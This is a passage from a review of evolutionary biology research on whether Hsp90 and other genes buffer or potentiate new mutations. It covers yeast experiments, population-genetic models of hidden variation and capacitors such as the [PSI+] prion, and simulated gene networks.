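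The new mutations interacted with Hsp90. In 27 of the 29 traits, the effect of the drug depended on the line. For example, the drug didn't change the distance between the nucleus and the cell wall in the ancestor, but it shortened it in some lines and lengthened it in others. A few unusual lines can't explain the pattern, because 17 different lines had the response that differed most from the ancestor's in at least one trait.

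If Hsp90 buffered mutations in general, the drug should have made the lines more different from one another. It made them significantly less different in 7 traits and more different in none. The team then repeated the experiment with strains from nature and with the offspring of a cross:

| Strains | Number | Variation between strains when the drug inhibited Hsp90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation accumulation lines | 94 | Lower in 7 traits, higher in none |
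| Ale yeasts | 36 | Tended to rise |
| Yeasts from diverse habitats worldwide | 24 | Tended to rise |
| A related wild species from one site in England | 18 | Tended to rise |
| Single-chromosome-set versions of those wild yeasts | 18 | Tended to rise |
| Recombinant offspring of two distant strains | 78 | Lower in 6 traits, higher in none |

The four natural collections count as three, because one descends from another, but they all differ from the mutation accumulation lines in the way the selection argument predicts. There is also independent evidence that selection had filtered the natural strains. They have far more genetic differences than the mutation accumulation lines, but their cells don't vary much more in shape, presumably because selection has removed many of the variants that would have altered it.

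As a control, the team also tested recombinant lines, which other researchers had bred by crossing two distantly related strains from the worldwide collection. The ancestor of the mutation accumulation lines might have had some peculiarity, such as a faulty gene for another chaperone, that made it respond oddly to the drug. In the recombinant lines, selection had acted on each parent's alleles, but only in combination with that parent's other alleles. A parent might have one variant that lengthens its cells and another that shortens them, and so look normal. Offspring that inherit only the first variant have long cells, an effect that was masked in the parent and so not exposed to selection.

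The recombinant lines responded like the mutation accumulation lines, so a peculiar ancestor is unlikely to explain that response. The recombinant lines carried natural alleles, but the tendency towards buffering disappeared once the cross had shuffled them. This suggests that selection on combinations of alleles contributes to the apparent buffering in nature.

The result for mutation accumulation lines is still modest. Most traits showed no clear change in variation, and one or two of the 29 tested would probably have shown a significant change by chance, because the team did not correct for multiple tests. But chance should produce increases as well as decreases, and the team found 13 decreases in the two sets of lines and no increases. The evidence against general buffering is therefore stronger than the evidence that Hsp90 usually potentiates new mutations.

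Earlier crosses in yeast and plants had given mixed results. Jarosz and Lindquist mapped Hsp90-dependent genetic differences that affected yeast growth. According to Richardson and colleagues, 63 of these had their effect when Hsp90 was low and 44 when it was normal, so potentiation was nearly as common as buffering. Buffering looked much more common in *Arabidopsis*. But Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues point out that the shapes typical of a plant line at low Hsp90 also appeared at normal Hsp90, though less often and in milder form. Hsp90 may therefore have been reducing chance variation in development within each line, rather than hiding differences between lines.

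### Resistance to accidents without resistance to mutations

Richardson and colleagues had already run a similar test on H2A.Z, a variant of one of the histone proteins that DNA winds around. H2A.Z helps control which genes are active. An earlier search had found that genetically identical yeast cells vary more in shape without it, which made it a good candidate for protecting against mutations too. The team deleted its gene, *HTZ1*, in 79 mutation accumulation lines and compared each with the same line with the gene intact.

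Variation among genetically identical cells was higher without H2A.Z in all 33 composite traits, and clearly so in 30, which confirms that H2A.Z reduces this variation. Differences between lines changed clearly in only nine traits, rising without H2A.Z in four and falling in five. H2A.Z therefore protects cell shape against small chance disturbances in growth and environment, but not against new mutations in general.

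Colonies of some lines switched colour back and forth, so those lines may have carried the Sup35 prion, which can itself reveal hidden variation. When the team excluded them, 43 pairs remained, and only four traits showed a clear change in how much the lines differed. Without H2A.Z, the lines differed more in three of these traits and less in one. This supports buffering slightly more than the result from all the lines, but it is still far from a general effect.

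This result weakens the idea that resistance to mutations comes automatically with resistance to environmental disturbance. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (2010) had supported that idea with a different measure of resistance to mutations, counting how many other genes a cell could not lose without serious harm once a particular gene was missing. But deleting whole genes is a poor substitute for naturally arising mutations, and counting only the combinations that do unusually badly leaves out mutations whose effects shrink in combination. The findings of both studies can therefore be correct for what each measured.

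In the typical trait, crossing accounted for 99.9 percent of the interaction between H2A.Z and the mutations. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also found that crossing dominated in all their collections, though less so in the natural ones. They take this as a sign that Hsp90 seldom acts specifically as a buffer or a potentiator. However, the percentages make changes in variation look smaller than they are, because the spreading term depends on the square of the difference between two standard deviations. In one H2A.Z trait, the variance between lines doubled from 0.042 to 0.083 when the gene was missing, yet spreading made up only 6.5 percent of the interaction. The directions in which the variances changed are better evidence against general buffering than the predominance of crossing is.

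### Gim3 and resistance to an antifungal drug

In *Genes involved in protein folding and chromatin organization buffer genetic variation* (2024), Frickel, Tawfeeq and colleagues searched the yeast genome for buffers other than Hsp90 and H2A.Z. They measured the fitness of 1.8 million mutated strains and found a small set of buffer genes. In a poster, Tawfeeq, Frickel and Verstrepen report that these genes had mostly negative interactions with random mutations, meaning that cells with a mutation usually did worse than expected when they also lacked the gene. This is good evidence that some genes reduce the harm of new mutations. Only 7 of yeast's 63 known chaperones had a significant buffering effect, so helping proteins fold isn't enough to make a gene a buffer.

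One of the strongest candidates was *GIM3*, whose protein, Gim3, is part of a chaperone that helps build the cell's internal skeleton. Tawfeeq, Konstantinidis and colleagues studied how Gim3 affects new mutations that let yeast grow on the antifungal drug fluconazole (*Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility*, 2026). They put the cells' only copy of *GIM3* on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that cells can lose, and used a chemical to cause roughly 100 mutations per genome. They then let some cells lose the plasmid and spread cells with and without it on a high dose of fluconazole.

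No colonies grew on fluconazole without the mutagen. Among mutated cells, those with *GIM3* produced 4.2 times as many colonies on the drug as those without it. Without the drug, cells with and without *GIM3* produced similar numbers of colonies, and lacking the gene did not make unmutated cells more sensitive to fluconazole. The best explanation is that many of the new mutations help a cell grow on the drug only if Gim3 is present, which means that *GIM3*, a gene that had stood out as a buffer, was potentiating these mutations.

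The team also removed *GIM3* from 217 mutants that had grown on fluconazole with the gene, and 182 of them then grew worse on the drug. This is weaker evidence of potentiation than the colony counts, because selection had already filtered these mutants. The team had chosen them because they grew on fluconazole while Gim3 was present, so they could not include a mutation that helps only when Gim3 is absent. Keeping only line B from the earlier example, whose unusual trait disappears without Hsp90, would bias the result in the same way. The colony counts compare cells with and without Gim3 before the drug has selected any mutants.

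The same bias may affect what researchers know about Hsp90. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues note that variants potentiated by Hsp90 are particularly common in populations that have recently adapted to something new, such as a drug. Selection for a new trait favours mutations that have an effect under current conditions, while stabilizing selection favours mutations that don't, so Hsp90 can look like a potentiator or a buffer depending on the population's history.

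In a further experiment, Tawfeeq and colleagues let 76 yeast populations adapt to a moderate dose of fluconazole for 20 days, then deleted *GIM3* in one fast-growing clone from each. On a high dose of the drug, the deletion impaired growth in 33 clones, improved it in 15 and had no clear effect in 28. Without the drug, it impaired growth in 23 and improved it in 35. Gim3's effect on growth therefore depended on the clone's mutations and on the conditions. These clones had also been through selection, so the figures don't measure how often Gim3 buffers or potentiates mutations in general.

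The evidence for buffering in this study is less direct. On plates without fluconazole, mutated cells formed smaller colonies if they lacked *GIM3*. This looks more like buffering than the potentiation Tawfeeq and colleagues describe, because it suggests that mutations do more harm when Gim3 is missing. But unmutated cells might also form smaller colonies without the gene, so the two effects need to be compared.

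Part of the disagreement about buffers is over terminology. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability*, a review from the same group, calls a gene a buffer gene if it influences the effects of an exceptionally broad set of mutations, whether it hides those effects or enables them. Hsp90 could meet this definition even if it made the average mutation more visible. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues would rather drop "buffer" and "potentiator" and speak only of epistasis. But changing the terms doesn't settle whether Hsp90 makes organisms more robust to mutations, and the broad definition makes it easy to mistake evidence that a gene interacts with mutations for evidence that it provides robustness.

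### How far the yeast results reach

The small number of mutations per line does not seriously weaken the Hsp90 experiment. The tendency towards potentiation persisted when Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues looked only at the 20 lines with a single mutation in a protein-coding gene, so it doesn't depend on several mutations acting together. The recombinant lines, which had far more genetic differences, gave the same result.

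A greater limitation is that the team mainly used one dose of the drug. They chose 8.5 μM because it barely slowed growth, whereas earlier studies of buffering in yeast had used 5 to 200 μM. Severe stress might leave cells with less working Hsp90 than this dose did, and a larger shortage could expose mutations that a mild one doesn't. But results from higher doses would be harder to interpret. When the team shortened the growth period without inhibiting Hsp90, the differences between lines tended to increase, so a dose that slowed growth could produce what looks like released variation for reasons that have little to do with Hsp90.

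The choice of traits matters most, because yeast cell shape varies continuously, while in flies Hsp90 has its strongest effects on traits that hardly ever vary, such as fixed bristle numbers. Suppose a bristle forms normally whenever a signal is above 50 units, and the usual signal is 100. A new mutation that removes 10 units has no visible effect. If a shortage of Hsp90 cuts the signal to 55, the same mutation prevents the bristle from forming. Hsp90 would then be protecting the trait against any new mutation of this size, even if selection had not filtered the mutations first. We can't learn how common this is from yeast cell shape. A direct test would use mutation accumulation lines of flies and compare their bristles and eyes at normal and reduced levels of Hsp90.

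Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues conclude that researchers should not describe Hsp90 as an agent of genetic canalization. That is reasonable for the traits they measured, and they are right that released variation in wild strains was never good evidence for canalization. But their experiment cannot support that conclusion for all traits in all organisms.

Evidence from bacteria also suggests that some chaperones reduce the harm of new mutations. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes mutation accumulation experiments in which heavily mutated bacteria made more of two chaperones, GroEL and DnaK. Extra GroEL improved the fitness of these bacteria but not that of their unmutated ancestors. In another experiment, lines of *Escherichia coli* with extra DnaK survived longer as mutations accumulated. Because these studies involved new mutations, the usual objection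 that selection has already filtered standing variation doesn't apply. But they tested whether adding a chaperone helps damaged cells, not whether reducing the normal supply makes cells more varied. They also measured survival and growth, and a chaperone could make mutations less harmful overall without reducing their effects on shape.

The difference matters for cancer treatment. Tumour cells accumulate many new mutations, and one argument for giving patients Hsp90 inhibitors is that tumours need Hsp90 to survive the damage. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues say their results challenge this argument, though not the separate argument that some tumours depend on particular Hsp90 clients. The review cites a finding that tumours with many mutations increase the activity of genes, including those for Hsp90, that help refold and degrade proteins. This fits the idea that chaperones help tumours cope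 with damaged proteins, but it doesn't show that Hsp90 reduces the effects of most tumour mutations.

The yeast results are compatible with the capacitor hypothesis, which doesn't require Hsp90 to reduce the effects of mutations on average. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues agree that stress could release the variants that Hsp90 buffers in natural populations, and perhaps help a population adapt. The amount of hidden variation that builds up depends on how often mutations like those in lines A and D arise and how long they last. The mutations that Hsp90 potentiates don't reduce that amount.

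## Population-genetic theory: when variation stays hidden and when a capacitor can be favoured

Hidden variation builds up in almost any population whose genes interact, so its release doesn't prove that a buffer evolved. Selection can favour a capacitor because of the adaptations it makes possible, but the best-developed models describe a yeast prion, and their conditions fit Hsp90 poorly.

### Hidden variation without a buffer

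Hermisson and Wagner's 2004 model shows how much variation a disturbance can release even if the normal state is no more robust than the disturbed one. In the model, many genes affect a trait that stabilizing selection keeps near a best value. Mutation adds new variants, selection removes those that shift the trait, and chance makes all of them more or less common (genetic drift). If mutations are rare, the variance that one gene contributes once these processes balance is roughly

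$$V = \frac{2Nua^2}{1 + 2Nsa^2}$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $u$ is the rate of new mutations in an individual's two copies of the gene, and $a^2$ is the average squared effect of a mutation on the trait. The strength of stabilizing selection is $s$, so an individual at a distance $d$ from the best value loses $sd^2$ in fitness. When $2Nsa^2$ is large, $V$ is close to $u/s$, which doesn't depend on $a$. Genes with larger effects therefore contribute no more variance, because selection keeps their variants rarer.

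Suppose a heat shock or a major mutation changes the effect of a gene's variants from $a$ to $b$. Their frequencies still reflect selection under the old conditions, so the gene's contribution becomes

$$V' = V\,\frac{b^2}{a^2}$$

If one gene's effect rises from 1 to 2 and another's falls from 2 to 1, new mutations are as disruptive on average as before, so no robustness is lost. But the first gene's contribution to the variance rises from $u/s$ to $4u/s$ while the second's falls from $u/s$ to $0.25u/s$, so the total variance more than doubles.

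Variants with no effect under the old conditions add even more, because selection never acted on them. If their effect becomes 1, they contribute $2Nu$, which is 20 times $u/s$ in a population of 10,000 with $s = 0.001$.

The older interpretation, that released variation shows canalization, relies on a simpler model. Hermisson and Wagner, in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, trace it to J. M. Rendel, who assumed that a trait depends on a single liability, as in the threshold model of genetic assimilation. A curve relates liability to the visible trait, and the trait is canalized where the curve is flat. A disturbance that moves the population to a steeper part of the curve increases the effects of all variants together. Under Rendel's assumption, released variation does mean that the normal state was more robust.

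The inference fails if the trait depends on two underlying quantities. If these are the axes of a map, contour lines join the points that give the same phenotype. Stabilizing selection removes individuals that are off the best contour but not those that differ along it, so the population becomes a long, thin cloud along that contour. A major mutation then moves the cloud to a region where the contours run in another direction. The cloud now crosses several contours, so individuals differ in phenotype. This can happen even if the slope is gentler there, so that new mutations have smaller effects than before.

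One fly study largely avoided this bias. In 1997, Gibson and van Helden compared the halteres of normal flies and *Ubx* mutants, using lines from different populations. The normal lines already differed, through drift or because different sizes and shapes were best in different places, so selection had not pushed them all towards one value. The mutation did not increase the variation. This is a single study of one organ, but it agrees with the later yeast experiments on mutations that selection had not filtered. Hermisson and Wagner reviewed the literature and found no convincing proof of genetic canalization.

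### Why selection for genetic buffering is weak

Buffering against mutations could still have evolved in the way Waddington proposed. In 1997, Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian calculated how strongly stabilizing selection would favour an allele that reduces the effects of other variants. As Hermisson and Wagner summarize the result, its advantage is

$$s_c = s\,C\,V_G$$

where $V_G$ is the trait's genetic variance and $C$ is, roughly, the share of it that the allele removes. Stronger stabilizing selection makes each departure from the best value more costly, but it also leaves fewer departures to prevent. If $U$ is the total mutation rate of the genes that affect the trait, $V_G$ is about $U/s$, so

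$$s_c \approx C\,U$$

The strength of stabilizing selection cancels out, and even a perfect buffer has an advantage of at most $U$. If ten genes affect the trait and each copy mutates once in 100,000 generations, $U$ is 0.0002. An allele that removes a tenth of the variance has an advantage of 1 in 50,000. Selection is effective only when an advantage exceeds roughly $1/N$, so in a population of 10,000, whether the allele spreads would depend mostly on chance.

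This limit doesn't apply to buffering against the environment. Selection can't use up environmental variance, because new accidents happen in every generation, so stronger stabilizing selection does give this buffering a stronger advantage. Hermisson and Wagner describe a case in Australian blowflies, in which a mutation that made the flies resistant to an insecticide also made their left and right sides less alike. In later generations, selection favoured variants of other genes that reduced this side effect.

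Genetic buffering might therefore be a by-product of environmental buffering. For example, a protein stable enough to survive heat may also tolerate a slightly destabilizing mutation. Draghi and Whitlock (2015) likewise discuss the possibility that as organisms evolve to resist chance disturbances of development, their resistance to mutations changes in parallel. The yeast experiment on H2A.Z shows that the two kinds of resistance don't always go together.

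Robustness can also arise without selection for stability. In many metabolic pathways, adding more of an enzyme raises the output steeply at first and then hardly at all. Selection for high output takes a population to the flat part of this curve, where losing half the enzyme makes little difference. Sewall Wright used this argument in 1929 to explain why one working copy of a gene is often enough. Ronald Fisher thought instead that selection had directly favoured protection against losing a copy.

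Another obstacle is that a population may be unable to buffer all its genes at once. Hermisson, Hansen and Wagner (2003), in *Epistasis in Polygenic Traits and the Evolution of Genetic Architecture*, modelled genes that alter one another's effects. With two genes, the trait is

$$x = y_1 + y_2 + \varepsilon y_1 y_2$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the genes' separate contributions and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of epistasis. The trait's sensitivity to changes in the first gene is $f_1 = 1 + \varepsilon y_2$, and its sensitivity to changes in the second is $f_2 = 1 + \varepsilon y_1$. Multiplying them gives $f_1 f_2 = 1 + \varepsilon x$, which equals 1 when the trait is at its best value of 0. A population that halves the effects of mutations in one gene, while keeping the same phenotype, must double the effects of mutations in the other. In the full model, selection buffered mainly the genes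 that mutate most often, frequently at the expense of others, and the trait as a whole did not generally become canalized.

These calculations assume that mutation is the only source of new variation. Migrants from places where a different phenotype is best can bring in much more, and Hermisson and Wagner report preliminary results in which selection for buffering was strong under such migration. The models therefore imply that Waddington's mechanism is unlikely in an isolated population with ordinary mutation rates, but they don't rule it out elsewhere.

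### Can selection favour evolvability?

In 1999, soon after Rutherford and Lindquist published their fly experiments, W. J. Dickinson and Jon Seger objected to the idea that a capacitor evolved because it sometimes releases variation, rather than because it usually hides it. A benefit in a drought thousands of generations away can't make an allele spread now. If most of the traits an allele releases are harmful, selection should eliminate the allele long before the drought comes.

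The usual reply is that environments have changed before, and the lineages that adapted may have been those with the allele. It would then be common today because of its past benefits, which requires no foresight. For this to work, the allele must do little enough harm to survive between changes, and the descendants that adapt must still carry it.

Sex makes the second condition hard to meet. In an asexual lineage, for example, a mutator allele stays with any useful mutation it produces, and the two spread together. With regular sexual reproduction between unrelated individuals, the association between them halves each generation if they are on different chromosomes, so only about a thousandth of it remains after ten generations. The useful mutation then spreads without the mutator, which continues to produce harmful mutations.

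There is now experimental evidence that selection can increase evolvability, which the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology calls the first of its kind in *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025). Researchers required lineages of bacteria to switch repeatedly between two forms, and replaced those that failed with descendants of those that succeeded. The experiment produced bacteria with a stretch of DNA that mutated about 10,000 times faster than before, which made switching easy. This refutes the claim that selection can never favour evolvability. But the bacteria reproduced asexually, the experimenters chose a regular pattern of change, and the fast-mutating DNA produced new mutations instead of revealing existing ones.

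### The yeast prion [PSI+]

Theorists have studied one capacitor, the yeast prion [PSI+], in particular detail. It is a clumped form of the protein Sup35 that makes cells sometimes read past the stop signals at the ends of genes. The clumps convert newly made Sup35 to the same form, and cells pass them to their offspring in the cytoplasm. A cell's descendants can therefore inherit the resulting traits without any change in their DNA.

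Griswold and Masel (2009), in *Complex Adaptations Can Drive the Evolution of the Capacitor [PSI+]*, collected estimates of how the prion behaves. It appears in about one cell in 100,000 per generation, and up to 60 times as often under stress. A mutation that destroys a particular stop signal is thousands of times rarer, at about one in 770 million cell divisions. But the prion has a much weaker effect, raising how often cells read past a stop signal from about 0.3 percent to 1 percent of the time, whereas a mutation makes them do it every time.

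The prion can therefore serve as a stopgap, giving a lineage a weak version of a useful trait that helps it grow until the right mutation occurs. Cells with the mutation no longer need the prion and can lose it, which completes genetic assimilation. Masel contrasts this with a mutation that partly disables Sup35, which would reveal the same variation but cause a lasting reduction in fitness.

Researchers dispute whether [PSI+] helps yeast. *Prion Switching in Response to Environmental Stress* reports that when the prion changes how yeast grows, the change is advantageous up to 25 percent of the time. At that point, extensive searches had found no wild yeast with the prion, and some researchers considered it a disease. Researchers have since found it in some wild strains, but it is rare enough that Masel thinks it is probably harmful most of the time. That fits the comparison with dormant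 seeds, because dormancy is also a disadvantage in most years.

### How often a lineage should reveal its variation

Masel's *Evolutionary capacitance may be favored by natural selection* (2005) calculates when revealing hidden variation is worth the cost. The model follows alleles that determine the probability that an individual reveals its hidden variation in a given generation. Changes that make revelation useful occur with probability $\theta$ per generation. The best rate of revelation depends on the population size, $N$:

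| Population size | Best rate of revelation | Selection for this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below a minimum | Zero | Acts against all revelation |
| Between the minimum and $1/\theta$ | Usually a little less than $\theta$ | Weak |
| Above $1/\theta$ | About $1/N$ | Strong, especially in very large populations |

A rough calculation explains the pattern. Suppose a useful change comes once in 100,000 generations, and revealing variation at any other time is fatal. In a population of a million, a rate of $1/N$ means that about one individual reveals its hidden variants in each generation. Over 100,000 generations, lineages with this rate shrink by about 10 percent relative to lineages that never reveal anything. This loss is small compared with the benefit of having individuals ready to adapt as soon as the change comes. In a population of 10,000, a rate of $1/N$ is 100 times higher, and these lineages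 would almost certainly die out before the change came. A lower rate is better there, although it may take longer to produce an adapted individual.

The minimum population size is usually small and grows only with $1/\sqrt{\theta}$, so it rises about tenfold if useful changes become 100 times rarer. Because the model includes random drift, it shows that selection for a capacitor can be strong enough to overcome drift. It predicts the prion's actual rate less well. For the population of 5 million that Griswold and Masel assume, the best rate would be about 1 in 5 million, but they estimate the actual rate at about 50 times that.

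### Why hidden variants can be better than new mutations

A capacitor would be little use if it released mostly lethal variants. In 2006, Masel argued that selection removes the worst of them in advance, because variants are rarely completely hidden. Even without the prion, for example, yeast reads past about 0.3 percent of stop signals, so the DNA beyond them has a slight effect.

Suppose the harm is proportional to how often a cell reads past the signal. A variant that would kill the cell if fully expressed then lowers its fitness by 0.3 percent while hidden. In a population of 5 million, selection is effective against disadvantages greater than about 1 in 5 million, so it easily removes this variant. A variant that reduces fitness by 0.001 percent when fully expressed reduces it by only 3 in 100 million while hidden, and selection has almost no effect on it. Selection therefore removes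 destructive variants from the hidden stock and leaves the mild ones, which are the most likely to be useful in a new environment. According to Masel, most new mutations either destroy something or have small effects, with few in between, so even weak selection separates the two groups well.

Selection against hidden variants is less effective in small populations. With the same 0.3 percent leakage, a population of 10,000 could accumulate variants that reduce fitness by up to about 3 percent when fully expressed.

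### Sex and adaptations that need several changes

Griswold and Masel tested whether a prion-forming allele can survive in yeast that sometimes mates when it competes with an allele that prevents new prions from forming. They call the second allele a "cheater" because cells that carry it avoid the harm of forming useless prions but can still acquire a useful one from a mate. In their simulation, the environment occasionally changes so that reading past certain stop signals becomes useful.

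Selection does not favour the prion-forming allele if reading past a single stop signal is enough for cells to adapt. In 5 million yeast cells with two copies of each gene, a mutation destroys any particular stop signal about once in 80 generations. Some cells will therefore soon have the mutation, which works better than the prion.

The result is different if two altered proteins have to work together. Cells with both mutations are extremely rare, but a prion makes a cell read past both stop signals at once. In one run, the prion spread through the population, which fixed the allele that forms it. The two mutations appeared later, recombination brought them together, and cells carrying both then replaced those that still had the prion.

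The prion-forming allele tolerates sex better than a mutator does because, until the mutations arrive, the new trait depends on the prion, so recombination can't move the adaptation into a cell without the prion. Outcrossing is also rare in yeast. Only about one offspring in 1,000 comes from sex, and only 1 percent of those come from random mating. When adaptation required two changes, the allele still succeeded with ten times as much sex, but with 100 times as much it needed strong selection for the new trait. The environment where the trait was useful also had to occur more than about once in 500,000 generations and last long enough for the prion to spread.

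These conditions are mild, apart from the requirement for two changes. Griswold and Masel show that selection would favour the allele if yeast sometimes needs such adaptations, but they do not show how often yeast needs them.

Trotter, Weissman and colleagues (2013) argue in *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation* that adaptations needing several changes may be common after hidden variation is released. They studied fitness valleys, in which each mutation is harmful alone but the full combination is beneficial. Valleys are especially hard to cross in a sexual population because selection keeps the separate mutations rare, and an individual with the whole combination will probably mate with one that lacks it, which breaks the combination up.

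Selection on hidden variants is weak, so they can become more common before they are released. There are also far more combinations of variants than single variants, since 100 variants form 4,950 pairs and nearly 4 million sets of four. Trotter and colleagues simulated how often a set would spread if it were advantageous, then multiplied the result by the number of available sets. With population sizes and mutation rates plausible for fruit flies, most of the predicted adaptations required more than one variant.

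The result depends heavily on the assumption that a set of four variants is about as likely to be advantageous as a single variant. Trotter and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion could fail if this probability falls by many orders of magnitude with each added variant. They also ignore the harm from other variants released at the same time, and they keep the relevant variants exposed until the combination either spreads through the population or becomes impossible. The model shows that hidden variation could help populations cross fitness valleys, but its estimate of how often this happens is very uncertain.

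### Evolvability without a capacitor

Robustness can speed up adaptation without any switch that reveals variation. *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) models a population in which a fraction $q$ of mutations are neutral, so $q$ measures robustness, and the rest change the phenotype. There are $P$ alternative phenotypes, but a single mutation can take a given genotype to only $K$ of them. A neutral mutation leaves the phenotype unchanged but replaces this set of $K$ with a new one.

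Suppose $P$ is 100, $K$ is 5, and the environment changes so that one of the 100 alternatives becomes the best while the others remain lethal. If $q$ is 0, every surviving individual has the same genotype, and there is a 95 percent chance that no single mutation can produce the best phenotype, which leaves the population stuck. If $q$ is 1, no mutation changes the phenotype. Adaptation is fastest at intermediate values of $q$, when neutral mutations have spread the population over many genotypes but enough other mutations still change the phenotype.

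If $K$ equals $P$, every genotype can reach the best phenotype, and robustness only slows adaptation. Larger populations and higher mutation rates also make robustness less helpful, because some individuals are likely to be one step from the best phenotype without it. For simulated RNA molecules of 40 letters, Draghi and colleagues estimated $K$ at about 19 and $P$ at more than 60,000, so the condition for a benefit is easily met. They found the same pattern when they simulated the evolution of these molecules.

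The neutral differences in this model are a kind of hidden variation because they alter the effects of later mutations. The model does not require stress to reveal them, nor does it require robustness to have evolved because it helps adaptation.

Nelson and Masel (2018), in *Evolutionary Capacitance Emerges Spontaneously during Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, simulated a changing environment in which selection for evolvability was impossible. Each mutation spread or disappeared before the next one arrived, so lineages that differed in their capacity to adapt never competed. When the environment changed, populations temporarily evolved higher rates of molecular error, which altered their phenotypes quickly. The errors also expressed normally unused sequences, which let selection remove the harmful ones. Later mutations that brought such sequences into use were then more often harmless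 or useful, so evolvability increased as a side effect. A population can therefore have a good stock of hidden variants without selection for evolvability, or even without a capacitor.

### How far the prion results apply to Hsp90

Selection for evolvability is a less convincing explanation for Hsp90 than for [PSI+], mainly because Hsp90 has so many other functions. If a capacitor let its lineage grow a hundredfold relative to others whenever the environment changed, and this happened once in 100,000 generations, its average advantage would be about 0.005 percent per generation. An allele that changed the supply of Hsp90 and altered fitness by 0.1 percent through its effect on protein folding would be under selection about 20 times as strong. Selection on folding would therefore usually determine how much Hsp90 a cell makes, regardless of the effect on hidden variation.

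In models of [PSI+], only a few individuals express the hidden variation and risk its harmful effects, while the rest of the population keeps the usual phenotype. When stress depletes Hsp90, the whole population is exposed to that risk at once, although there is less fitness to lose if the usual phenotype is already failing.

A yeast lineage keeps its prion for about 100,000 generations on average, which is long enough for selection to replace it with mutations that have the same effect, a process called genetic assimilation. But Hsp90 function may recover as soon as the stress ends, perhaps long before assimilation can happen.

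Flies, fish and flour beetles also mate with other individuals in every generation. Griswold and Masel found that this much sex would prevent selection from favouring [PSI+] in their model of two changes, though they didn't model Hsp90. A similar problem would apply to an allele that made Hsp90 run short more easily, because once selection had made a released trait independent of the shortage, recombination would separate the trait from that allele.

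Many other genes also seem able to release hidden variation. Masel cites a search of the fly genome that found many new sites where deletions revealed hidden variation, but *Hsp83*, the fly gene for Hsp90, was not among them. If losing almost any well-connected gene can do this, the effect is more likely to be a common consequence of epistasis than a special function for which selection kept Hsp90.

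## Simulated gene networks: robustness that nothing selected for

Simulated populations of gene networks become robust to mutations even when no phenotype is better than any other, as long as the simulation discards networks whose gene activity never settles into a steady pattern. Removing almost any gene from an evolved population then reveals hidden variation, which makes Hsp90 look less special. Experiments on yeast support part of this. But the results depend on modelling choices, above all on counting a network as dead if it never settles.

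### A gene network as a matrix

Andreas Wagner (not the Wagner who worked with Hermisson) introduced the standard model in the 1990s, and Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, generalized it. The model describes a group of genes that switch one another on and off. The genotype is a matrix $W$, in which the entry $w_{ij}$ is the effect of gene $j$'s product on gene $i$. It is positive if the product activates the gene, negative if it represses it and 0 if it has no effect. The activity of gene $i$ at step $t$ is $s_i(t)$, which runs from −1 (off) to +1 (fully on). Development starts from a fixed pattern of activity and repeats one calculation:

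$$s_i(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t)\Big), \qquad f(x) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-ax}} - 1$$

The model sums the influences on each gene, and $f$ turns the total into a new activity level. At the usual setting, $a = 100$, the curve is so steep that genes are nearly always fully on or fully off. If the pattern settles within 100 steps, the steady pattern is the phenotype; otherwise, the individual dies.

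Ng and Kinjo (2022) point out in *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution* that this is mathematically a recurrent neural network, with genes as units and $W$ as the connection weights. Here the weights change through random mutation and selection, whereas training a neural network adjusts them to reduce errors.

Two individuals can have different matrices but the same phenotype. Suppose gene 1 responds to genes 2 and 3, which are both on. In one individual $w_{12}$ is 2 and $w_{13}$ is 1, so gene 1's total input is 3. In another the weights are 2 and −1, so the total is 1. Gene 1 is on in both. Without gene 2, the totals are 1 and −1, and gene 1 switches off in the second individual only.

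### Robustness without a preferred phenotype

Siegal and Bergman started each population with 500 copies of one random network of 10 genes. The founder had to reach a steady state, which became the best phenotype. To make each member of the next generation, the program:

1. picks two parents at random and takes each row of the matrix from one or the other, so that the offspring inherits all the influences on a gene together;
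2. replaces entries with new random numbers, at a rate that gives roughly one offspring in ten a mutation;
3. runs development and discards the offspring if it doesn't settle;
4. keeps the offspring with a probability equal to its fitness, $F = e^{-D/\sigma}$.

Here $D$ is the distance from the best phenotype and $\sigma$ is the tolerance of selection. Reversing one gene out of ten makes $D$ 0.1, which gives a fitness of 0.37 if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 0.90 if $\sigma$ is 1. If $\sigma$ is infinite, all steady phenotypes are equally fit. The program repeats these steps until it has 500 offspring, and continues for 400 generations. To measure robustness, Siegal and Bergman changed one entry of an individual's matrix at a time and recorded how far the phenotype moved.

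Sensitivity to mutations soon fell sharply under strong selection for the founder's phenotype, and about as quickly under weaker selection. It also fell when all steady phenotypes were equally good, even though phenotypes drifted away from the founder's. In that case, pairs of parents that produced stable offspring more often still contributed more to the next generation. Siegal and Bergman removed this advantage by letting each pair reproduce until it had one stable offspring, and robustness still evolved.

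They infer that stabilizing selection has two parts, selection for a particular phenotype and selection for reaching any steady state at all, and that the second part may be enough to explain robustness. They admit that it's hard to imagine a natural situation in which development must reach a steady state but it doesn't matter which one. They argue that selection for stability would also operate when it does matter. Networks that evolved without a preferred phenotype are robust but not canalized in the strict sense, because selection never favoured one phenotype over another.

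In Wagner's original version, a network that never settled had a fitness of $e^{-1/\sigma}$, which rises to 1 as $\sigma$ grows. Turning off selection for a phenotype by making $\sigma$ large would therefore also have turned off selection for stability. Siegal and Bergman instead gave these networks a fitness of 0 whatever the value of $\sigma$.

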